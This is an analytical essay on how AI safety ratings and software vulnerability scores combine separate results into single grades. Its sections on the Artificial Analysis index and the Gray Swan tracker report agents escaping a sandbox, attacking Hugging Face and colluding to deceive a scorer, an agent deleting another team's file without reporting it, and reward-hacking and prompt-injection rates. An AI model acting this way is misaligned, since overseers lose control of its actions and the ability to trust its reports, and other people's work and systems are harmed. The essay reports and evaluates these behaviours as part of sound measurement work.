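Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. By that standard, TruthfulQA was close to being another test of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to ability and computing power. Negative correlations matter just as much for an index. If a publisher averages TruthfulQA with WMDP, a more capable model will tend to gain on the first and lose on the second, and the average will hide both changes.

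BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, some of which state the answer in the text. Ren and colleagues found that results on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with general ability, and criticised Google DeepMind for presenting them as a measure of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' warning has not had much effect on how companies report bias, and BBQ is often the only bias result they publish when they release a model.

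The scoring rule can also affect how strongly a safety test's results correlate with general ability. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.71 when they scored R-Judge by models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records.

R-Judge's official score, F1, can be high for a model that makes no distinction between safe and unsafe records. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction p of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2p / (1 + p). In R-Judge p is 0.527, so that model would score 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent.

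General ability does not fully explain safety test results. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, though the margin of error is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about misuse but not about safety in general. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that models' readiness to take dangerous actions was largely unrelated to their general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was among the most capable models it covered and among the most willing to take such actions.

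The worry that safety tests measure general ability therefore applies to particular benchmarks and scoring rules, and a publisher can check for it. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with general ability. It would also be useful to report this correlation for each component of a composite score.

### The price index reply

Defenders of a single score can accept these findings and still argue that an index doesn't have to measure one underlying trait. A consumer price index combines rent, food and fuel, and is still useful when rents rise while fuel gets cheaper.

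In measurement theory, low correlations between safety tests count against a single score only if the score is meant to reflect one underlying trait. In a "reflective" model, a trait causes the results, as a general ability might cause good marks in several exams, so the results should correlate. In a "formative" model, the results make up the total. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, describes a formative construct as a weighted score of its parts. Those parts need not correlate, and high correlations are, if anything, a problem because they suggest double counting.

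CAIS, whose researchers led the work on safetywashing, averages six risk tests in its own index. This is consistent with that work, in which Ren and colleagues objected to safety tests that track general ability, not to averaging.

The reply is sound, but it leaves the publisher with more to justify. If several tests reflect one trait, leaving one out does little harm, because the others still measure that trait. Leaving a part out of a formative index, such as biological weapons, changes what the index measures, and the remaining parts can't make up for it. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) therefore treats content validity, or whether the parts cover the whole subject, as a mandatory check for formative measures.

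A single safety score also needs a justification for the weight it gives each test. Statisticians can weight a price index by what households spend, so the index measures how much more the same shopping costs. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is to weight each kind of failure by its expected harm, but nobody can yet estimate that harm well for the worst cases.

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, objects to both models. He argues that outcomes usually have several causes, not one, and that formative models misdescribe how a constructed measure relates to those causes. If a safety index falls five points, for example, any harm that follows comes from the particular results that fell, not from the fall in the index itself.

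A buyer can still use the total if its weights suit the buyer's purpose. Over-refusal is a serious problem for a pharmacy whose staff ask about dangerous doses every day, while a company that runs a homework helper for children might accept many needless refusals to avoid one harmful answer. No single weight on refusals suits both, but each can apply its own if the publisher reports the rates of needless refusals and harmful answers separately.

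## Ratings of AI models and developers

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index covered 56 models at launch. It uses the same weighting for all readers, whether they are pharmacies or homework companies, and gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are so serious. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, so readers don't have to rely on the combined figure.

### What a refusal score tells a buyer

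Four of the index's five evaluations come from public benchmarks, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth itself to test whether models still refuse when users try common workarounds.

The risk taxonomy launched with the index has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index covers parts of only two. Under cybersecurity, it tests how models respond to requests for help with attacks. Under content, it includes self-harm, child safety and weapons capable of mass casualties. It leaves privacy, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias for later versions.

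Artificial Analysis left these out on purpose, because it wanted to start with harms that almost everyone condemns and avoid areas where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. This is a good reason, since few people would dispute that a model should refuse to help with a chemical weapon, whereas a score for ideological bias would depend on the publisher's own idea of neutrality. But without these areas, the index mostly measures refusals, so the name "Safety Index" is too broad. The index has weak construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after.

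The gap is easiest to see in the incidents that Artificial Analysis cites as a reason for the index, in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one from July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The agents were working on an assigned task, so a test of how often they refuse harmful requests would have given little warning of what they did.

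A buyer needs to know the exact weights behind a combined score, even one that covers only refusals. Scale AI, which publishes FORTRESS, gives each model a risk score for its responses to harmful requests and a separate over-refusal score for harmless ones. It ranks models by risk score and prints the over-refusal score alongside. The table below uses four of the results that *FORTRESS* reported in 2025. Each of its last two columns shows a weighted average of the two scores, after subtracting each from 100 so that higher is better. The weight on risk differs slightly between the two columns.

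| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Combined, 2/3 weight on risk | Combined, 70% weight on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 55.3 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 47.9 | 45.3 |

OpenAI's o1 ranks first at a weight of two thirds, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first at 70%, and the two tie at a weight of about 68.6%. No buyer could say which weight is right, but the two models suit different uses. Claude refused more than one in five of the harmless requests, about four times as many as o1. Both weights leave a large gap between these models and the other two, so a combined score is much better for identifying weak models than for choosing between strong ones.

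A buyer can reasonably use the index to shortlist proprietary models for a public chatbot if the main worry is people asking for help with serious crimes. The index is a poor guide to whether an agent can be trusted with a company's files. Comparisons between proprietary and open-weight models need care because Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety classifiers.

Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model itself from refusals by the developer's API, the online service through which other software uses the model. A buyer who gets the same model from another cloud provider may not get the same filters, so the model's own refusals are more relevant to that buyer.

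### One tracker, several rankings

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers some of what the Safety Index leaves out, including how agents behave when nobody has asked them to do anything harmful. An overall score would be hard to interpret, as the two tests with the most press coverage show.

The first is the Reward Hacking benchmark. "Reward hacking" means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly. Faisal reports that the benchmark's 25 scenarios take place in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

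The second tests how well agents resist prompt injection. Gray Swan's results on the two tests put different companies in front:

| Model | Reward hacking | Successful prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | between 8.0% and 19.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | between 8.0% and 19.5% | 2.5% |
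| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | | 94.3% |

Blank cells mark results missing from press reports on the tracker. The prompt injection figures come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Faisal gives the range for the Gemini 4 models as a group.

Gemini 4 Argon is among the models that best resist prompt injection, but it cheats at least ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might still prefer Argon. If the agent works only on internal files and its results are hard to check, the cheating matters more. Averaging the two test results would hide the difference that should decide which model a company buys.

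The percentages in a profile don't always mean the same thing. The reward hacking figure is a share of runs. Faisal describes the injection figure for Nemotron as 94.3% "of 15 attempts", but 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number, so the figure is probably the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 15 tries. Gray Swan's 2.9% for attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards is for a single attempt. Someone who compares 2.3% with 2.9% without checking this will think the two defences are about equally strong.

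The results are also less precise than they look. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers nearly the whole range between GPT-6.2 Astra's result and the best Gemini 4 model's. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be noise, but the order within the leading group could easily change if Gray Swan reran the test.

Gray Swan ranks the models on cheating and also gives a target. According to its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%" because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. An agent with 20 such chances a day would cheat about once every six days at a rate of 0.8%, and on most days at 4.1%. On this reasoning, even the second-best developer is far from the target, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

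The tracker has no overall score, but people still treat it as if it had one. Faisal introduces it as a ranking of how often agents cheat, and TechRadar's headline is also about cheating. In effect, these reports gave all the weight to one benchmark and ignored the other 16. A publisher who dislikes composite scores therefore still has to consider which result readers will see first. An average with published weights might have been less misleading than a headline about a single test, although neither would help the buyer whose agent reads emails from strangers.

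### What a C+ covers

The Future of Life Institute's index rates companies so that comparisons between them create "reputational pressure" to meet higher standards, according to the institute's material on the winter 2025 edition. A simple grade suits that purpose because journalists can report it in a sentence.

In the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies. The institute sorted its 37 indicators into six domains. Experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged those grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

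| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
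| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. If the institute had used each company's worst result instead of its average, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. A reader who cares mainly about extreme risks would find those grades more informative, since they show that the reviewers thought no company was well prepared.

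The overall grade can also mislead a buyer. Meta came fourth, well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. But in current harms, the domain that includes safety benchmark results, Meta got a D- and the two Chinese companies each got a C-. Meta's lead comes from its grades in other domains, such as governance, which are useful to an investor or a regulator but give a buyer little information about how a model will behave. If reviewers weighted all nine current harms indicators equally, the four that come from model benchmarks would determine about 7% of the overall grade.

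A single indicator can matter little. Military use, which the institute added in this edition, is one of nine indicators in current harms. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the company's system had been used. The institute also records, in Anthropic's favour, that the company had lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

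Anthropic got a B- in the current harms domain, the best grade of any company. The experts graded whole domains, so there is no separate grade for the military use indicator. If indicators and domains were weighted equally, military use would make up one ninth of the domain grade and one fifty-fourth of the total. A company that fell from an A to an F on military use would lose only about 0.07 points from its total score. Anthropic could lose that much and still come first with a C+.

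Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, describes Anthropic's top grade and its reported link to the school strike as a contradiction. Arithmetically, the two are compatible, because a high average can include a serious failing. Krishan also writes that Anthropic is the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, but the experts gave it a C+. Readers can easily mistake the best of nine mediocre grades for a verdict that a company is safe. An itemised entry on military use, setting the lost contract against the reported link to the strike, would make that mistake less likely.

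The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. The institute rounds down, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for the C+ that OpenAI had in the winter edition. If four experts graded OpenAI in one domain, and two of them had each given it a C+ instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.025, enough to keep the C+. Two of the indicators and one of the seven experts were also new, so part of any change between editions may come from changes to the rating rather than to the company.

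The institute acknowledges several other limitations. It relies mainly on public information and assumes official reports are truthful. It can't judge how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. One reviewer called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks leave out many real harms, such as chatbots encouraging users to harm themselves. The institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor.

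It also acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. It defends the choice on the grounds that experts can emphasise whatever they think is critical, which a fixed formula would prevent. This is reasonable when nobody knows the right weights. However, because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't see whether the experts broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D. Publishing the spread of grades in each domain, without names, would show this and would take almost no extra work.

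Developers of open-weight models, such as Mistral, have some grounds for saying that the index doesn't suit them. One indicator covers protection against fine-tuning (further training) that removes a model's safeguards. A company can control who fine-tunes its model only if it keeps the weights private.

This doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three ranked higher. The institute recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its weak benchmark results. Mistral could do all of this and still release open-weight models. A stronger complaint would be that the index gives no credit for the benefits of openness, such as letting outside researchers examine a model directly.

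### Grades relative to other models

The Future of Life Institute's experts grade against absolute standards. MLCommons takes a different approach in AILuminate, its benchmark for chat systems, and grades each system mainly by comparing it with a reference system. Testers send the system prompts in 12 hazard categories:

- physical hazards: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass casualty
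- non-physical hazards: non-violent crime, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- hazards that depend on context: sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

Automated evaluators then decide which replies violate the benchmark's standard. The reference system combines results from relatively safe open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The share of violating replies determines the grade:

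| Grade | Violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all replies |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If 2% of the reference system's replies violate the standard, systems with violation rates of 1.1% and 2.9% are both rated Good, although the second fails more than twice as often. A third system at 3.1% is rated Fair, despite having nearly the same rate as the second. A system at 7% is rated Poor, even though it handles 93% of the prompts acceptably.

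If MLCommons then switched to a better reference system with a rate of 1%, the system with 1.1% would stay Good, but the one with 2.9% would drop to Fair even though it hadn't changed. Grading systems relative to others keeps the grades from becoming too easy to earn as the technology improves, but buyers need to know the date of the grade and the reference system's actual rate. Without these, they know only that a system graded "Good" is about as safe as some small models were at the time.

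MLCommons says one limitation of the benchmark is that its grades are relative. It also warns that the results are substantially uncertain because they depend on which prompts are sampled, the automated evaluators make mistakes, and a system can answer the same prompt differently each time. This uncertainty matters most near the boundary between two grades. If the true rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 3.3%, the system in the example could be either Good or Fair, but a one-word grade wouldn't show that.

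The benchmark uses one artificial prompt at a time and doesn't test longer conversations, so it can't show whether a chatbot that responds well to a first message about suicide would still do so after an hour of conversation. For a company building a companion app, this gap would matter more than the difference between two neighbouring grades.

AILuminate has two features that other publishers could copy. MLCommons gives a grade for each hazard as well as an overall one, so a buyer can check the category that matters most. It also keeps its official test prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train a system to pass. But this means outsiders can't examine the individual prompts behind a disputed grade, and have to trust MLCommons and its automated evaluators.

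### Letter grades and approval

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 with several AI security companies. RiskRubric gives models letter grades from A to F, based on scores for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. It is meant to help companies decide which models their staff may use. Noma Security worked on the testing, and Haize Labs and Harmonic Security also contributed.

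If a rating gave six areas equal weight, a model with 95 in five of them and 40 in security would average about 86, a B on the usual American scale. A bank that approved every model with a B or better would approve this one despite its weak security. The bank could avoid this by requiring at least 80 for security. This is a gate, a minimum that a model must meet on one item whatever its other results.

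Approval also depends on how a company will use a model, which whoever assigns the grade can't know. A model with poor privacy results might be acceptable for writing marketing slogans but not for summarising medical records. Security teams could sensibly use a letter grade to reject the worst models quickly, leaving more time to examine the rest. But if they approve models on the grade alone, they are relying on someone who has never seen their systems to do part of their job.

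Reputation is an odd component of a model's safety score. A developer's record may help predict problems that tests have missed, but a widely trusted developer can still release a model with a serious flaw. If reputation can compensate for weak security results, a new company has to do better in the tests than a well-regarded one to get the same grade.

### Who pays the raters

All five publishers have interests that could affect their ratings. For the Safety Index, the main concern is its partners' interests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the taxonomy that Artificial Analysis built into the index. Industry partners also helped identify the harms it covers. NVIDIA makes open-weight models and is expected to buy Hugging Face, which also supports the taxonomy. OpenAI, Anthropic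 and Google are not on the list of partners.

These companies had a chance to shape the scope of the index in their own favour, but there is little sign that they did. For example, testing open-weight models without safety classifiers makes those models look worse. The arrangement would be more worrying if later versions left out areas where the partners' models do badly. Readers will be able to check this against the list of areas that Artificial Analysis has promised to add.

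Gray Swan has a more direct conflict of interest, because it sells private evaluations to the AI developers whose models it rates. It pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also works with NVIDIA on 12 benchmarks. Fakti.bg includes these in the tracker's total of 17, while Faisal describes them as future additions. NVIDIA's Nemotron model had the worst prompt injection result in the press reports, so the partnership evidently didn't stop Gray Swan from publishing it.

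One such result can't rule out subtler influence, such as choosing benchmarks that suit paying customers. The best protection is that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment free of charge, so a rival or a sceptical academic can look for signs of favouritism without trusting the policy.

MLCommons depends on its members, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and its AILuminate benchmark grades systems from companies like these. There are good reasons to involve developers, who know a great deal about how models fail, but they also share an interest in a standard that most of them can meet. AILuminate's reference system, made from small open-weight models, sets a fairly modest standard, although the fixed 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade is demanding.

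Security companies such as those behind RiskRubric sell protection against AI risks, so they may gain customers if models look dangerous. Their tests may still be accurate, but a buyer has reason to be wary if a poor grade comes with an offer to fix the problem.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't sell services to the companies it grades, and it says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. But it campaigns on AI policy. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and a third covers the company's stance on AI regulation. One of the seven experts founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

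A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if its engineering is excellent. The institute could fairly reply that a company's lobbying affects public safety and that readers can see all of this in the list of indicators. But readers who don't share the institute's views on superintelligence have a reason to look at the domain grades and give less weight to information sharing, the domain that contains all three of these indicators. Anthropic would still come first without that domain, since it has the best or joint best grade in each of the other five.

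Raters also use each other's work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute's index includes benchmark results from CAIS and Stanford, takes its indicators for safety frameworks from the non-profit SaferAI, and uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, with later additions of its own. If a company does well in both the CAIS and the Future of Life Institute rankings, the two results are partly based on the same evidence.

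| Scheme | What it rates | Components | Aggregation rule | Public evidence on individual items | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models | 5 evaluations | Mean with more weight on refusals | Partial: four of the evaluations are based on public benchmarks | Artificial Analysis, which sells AI data and benchmarking |
| Gray Swan Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models, including as agents | 17 benchmarks | No overall score | Yes, for each model and environment | Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to developers |
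| Future of Life Institute AI Safety Index | Companies | 37 indicators in 6 domains | Equal-weight mean of domain scores, turned into a letter | Yes, in grading sheets, but individual experts' grades are confidential | The institute, which relies on donations |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Chat systems | 12 hazard categories | Rate of violating replies, mostly compared with a reference system | Partial: grades for each hazard, but private test prompts | MLCommons, which has AI developers among its members |
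| RiskRubric | Models | 6 areas | Scores combined into a letter | Partial: scores for each area | The Cloud Security Alliance and its security industry partners |

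## Ratings of software security

Security teams have been scoring software flaws for about two decades, and they still argue about whether the scores help. The main scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, owns the system and lets anyone use it.

Companies need a way to decide which flaws to fix first. According to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, more than 25,000 flaws became public in 2022, and more than half had scores in the top two bands, "High" and "Critical". A company that fixes only the flaws in those bands therefore still has to fix most of them.

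### From answers to a number

A CVSS score starts as a list of answers. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has 11 required questions, called base metrics, about how hard a flaw is to exploit and what an attacker gains. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* works through a flaw in a network device that gives an attacker complete control of it:

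| Base metric | Possible answers | This flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network, a neighbouring network, on the system itself, physically present | Anywhere on the network |
| Defences the attacker must get round | Low, high | Low |
| Special conditions the attack needs | None, present | None |
| Access rights the attacker needs | None, low, high | None |
| Action by another user | None, passive, active | None |
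| Harm to the device's confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | None, low, high | High on all three |
| The same harms to other systems (three metrics) | None, low, high | None on all three |

The previous version, 3.1, had eight metrics. It gave each answer a numerical value and put the values into a formula. For a flaw like this one, which doesn't affect other systems, the calculation was:

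- Ease of exploitation: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Score: 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

The four decimals in the first line stand for an attack over the network, low complexity, no access rights needed and no user action needed. The 0.44 is 1 minus 0.56, where 0.56 is the value for a high impact. The formula cubes 0.44 because there are three kinds of impact.

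Version 4.0 dropped this formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity. It used experts' comparisons to rank the groups, then spread them over the available scores, keeping the severity bands in line with version 3. An analyst, or more often an online calculator, looks up the score for a flaw's group and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst in that group.

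The group depends on six ratings, and 0 is the most severe level in each. The network device flaw gets 0 on five of them and 2, the mildest level, for its effect on other systems. Its group has a score of 9.3 and nothing is subtracted from it, so the flaw falls in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0.

This base score assumes that nothing protects the device and that attackers already have a working exploit. An organisation that uses the device can then change the answers to fit its own situation. FIRST gives these results for the same flaw:

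| How the organisation protects the device | Score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.3 |
| Behind a firewall | 8.7 |
| Accessible only from its own console | 8.6 |
| Behind a firewall and a system that blocks known attacks | 7.7 |
| Both of these, and switched on only some of the time | 7.7 |

The last row is correct, even though a device that is often off is harder to attack. Version 4.0 puts flaws with one obstacle of this kind in the same group as flaws with two, and it has no milder group.

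Very different flaws can also share a score. Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014, let attackers read secrets such as private encryption keys from a server's memory. Mend.io's database entry, *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), gives it a base score of 8.7, the same as the network device behind its firewall. Shared scores are unavoidable because the base metrics allow 104,976 combinations of answers but only 101 scores. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the answers, in a coded line called a vector string.

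Version 4.0 changed some of the questions too. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reported that critics had complained that version 3.1 didn't adequately represent human safety or industrial control systems. A vendor can now flag that a flaw could injure people, but this doesn't affect the score. Only the organisation using the product can make safety affect the score, by changing its own answers.

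### Disputes over CVSS

*Towards Improving CVSS*, a 2018 paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), makes several of the main criticisms. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, quote its criticism that the formula isn't "empirically or theoretically justified". Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the 9.8 above, but doing so doesn't show why one half of the sum uses 8.22 and the other 6.42.

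Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the SEI paper, later helped to test the formula by comparing version 3's base scores with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). On average, a score was 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with those experts. The largest gap was 0.40, within the 0.5 that the specification allows.

The formula therefore reproduces the maintainers' judgement well. But Mell and colleagues point out that they had no ground truth to measure against, so their test can't show that the maintainers are right. The reliance on judgement is at least more explicit in version 4.0, because its scores come from expert comparisons.

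A second criticism is that people read severity as risk. Severity is how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, while risk also depends on how likely exploitation is and what the organisation would lose. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported the SEI researchers' view that too many organisations use base scores to determine their risk. Art Manion, one of those researchers, described himself as a CVSS contributor in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017).

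In practice, severity and risk differ greatly. FIRST says that only 3% to 5% of published flaws have known exploits, but base scores are calculated as if every flaw had one. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* reports no correlation between a flaw's CVSS score and whether attackers exploit it. Some rules still use the score as a cutoff. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 mentions payment card rules that bar any flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

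FIRST replies that nobody should use the base score alone. CVSS version 4.0 has a separate label for each kind of score, so "CVSS-B" means base metrics only, while "CVSS-BTE" also includes current threats and the user's environment. An Intel employee who signs as Bruce made the same point more bluntly in a 2019 mailing list thread, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, writing that the misuse was "a vulnerability management 101 problem" and not a fault in CVSS.

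The reply describes the design fairly, but it doesn't change what readers do. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 70% of CVSS users wanted to adapt base scores with the optional ones, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. Vendors usually publish only the base score because they don't know how each customer has set up the product. Somebody then has to adjust that score for every flaw and every system, and a busy team may well skip this.

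The third criticism is that trained scorers disagree, and the evidence for this one is good. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had been scoring flaws with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four flaws using version 3.1.

One of the flaws was a common website flaw in which an attacker plants code in a page that runs when somebody visits. 58% of participants said the attack needed action by a user, which is the answer in FIRST's examples. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope, a metric that records whether a flaw affects other components, for all five flaws that the researchers analysed for it.

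Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, which is a lot for a scale with only five bands.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people scored vulnerabilities. Those who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score.

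The researchers chose metrics and flaws that experts found contentious, so ordinary flaws probably cause less disagreement. Version 4.0 also fixed two of the problems by removing the Scope metric and adding a new answer, "passive", for cases where a user only has to visit an infected page.

These people disagreed about the individual answers, before any formula combined them. A list without a score would have had the same problem, but readers could have seen which answer was in dispute. Berg and colleagues likewise found that rating agencies disagreed more over measurement than over weights. One participant in the CVSS survey said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

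### A decision tree instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) keeps the questions but does not produce a score. The SEI created it in 2019 with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. "Stakeholder-specific" means different organisations can use different decision trees. CISA developed one in 2020 for government bodies and critical infrastructure.

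CISA's tree asks four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? (no, there is only a proof of concept, or yes)
- Can attackers automate the attack? (no or yes)
- How much control does the attacker gain? (partial or total)
- How much could an attack harm the organisation's mission or the public? (low, medium or high)

The answers lead to one of four outcomes, which Radical Notion's *What is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?* lists as Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means doing the same but watching the flaw more closely. Attend means fixing it sooner than usual, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible, with senior managers involved.

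The network device flaw gives an attacker total control. If attackers can also automate the attack, the outcome depends on the other two answers:

| Exploitation | Possible harm to the mission or public | CVSS base score | SSVC outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Low | 9.3 | Track |
| Proof of concept only | High | 9.3 | Attend |
| Active, but on a less important device | Low | 9.3 | Attend |
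| Active | High | 9.3 | Act |

An organisation that used CVSS's optional metrics would also get different scores in some of these cases. But it would still need a rule for turning a score of, say, 7.7 into a deadline, whereas SSVC sets the deadline with its decision tree.

The tree is also easier to challenge. It has 36 possible combinations of answers (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), so a manager can read every one and object to a particular outcome. But a tree still trades one consideration against another. In the table, active attacks on an unimportant device lead to the same outcome as a proof of concept against an important one. Somebody had to decide that these two cases deserve the same urgency, just as somebody has to choose the weights in an average.

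SSVC also doesn't rank flaws that have the same outcome, so a team with 50 flaws marked "Act" has to find another way to order them. People can disagree about how much harm an attack would do, much as they disagree about CVSS metrics. CISA says SSVC has helped it to prioritise better, but the agency helped to create the system.

The two approaches can be partly combined. CERT/CC, the SEI's coordination centre for security flaws, has turned CVSS 4.0 into decision tables that give a severity band instead of a number.

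### Scorecard and the Best Practices Badge

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs two schemes that rate whole software projects rather than individual flaws, one producing a score and the other a list.

OpenSSF launched Scorecard in November 2020 to reduce the manual work of checking a project's security, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022). The tool runs 18 automated checks, such as whether developers review each other's code, and scores each one from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average weighted by OpenSSF's rating of the risk behind each check: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

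In this average, high scores on other checks can largely offset a low score on one. For example, a project with more than nine known, unfixed flaws gets 0 on one of the high-risk checks. That check has a weight of 7.5, and the 18 weights add up to 105, so if the project scored 10 on everything else, its overall score would be 10 × 97.5/105, or about 9.3.

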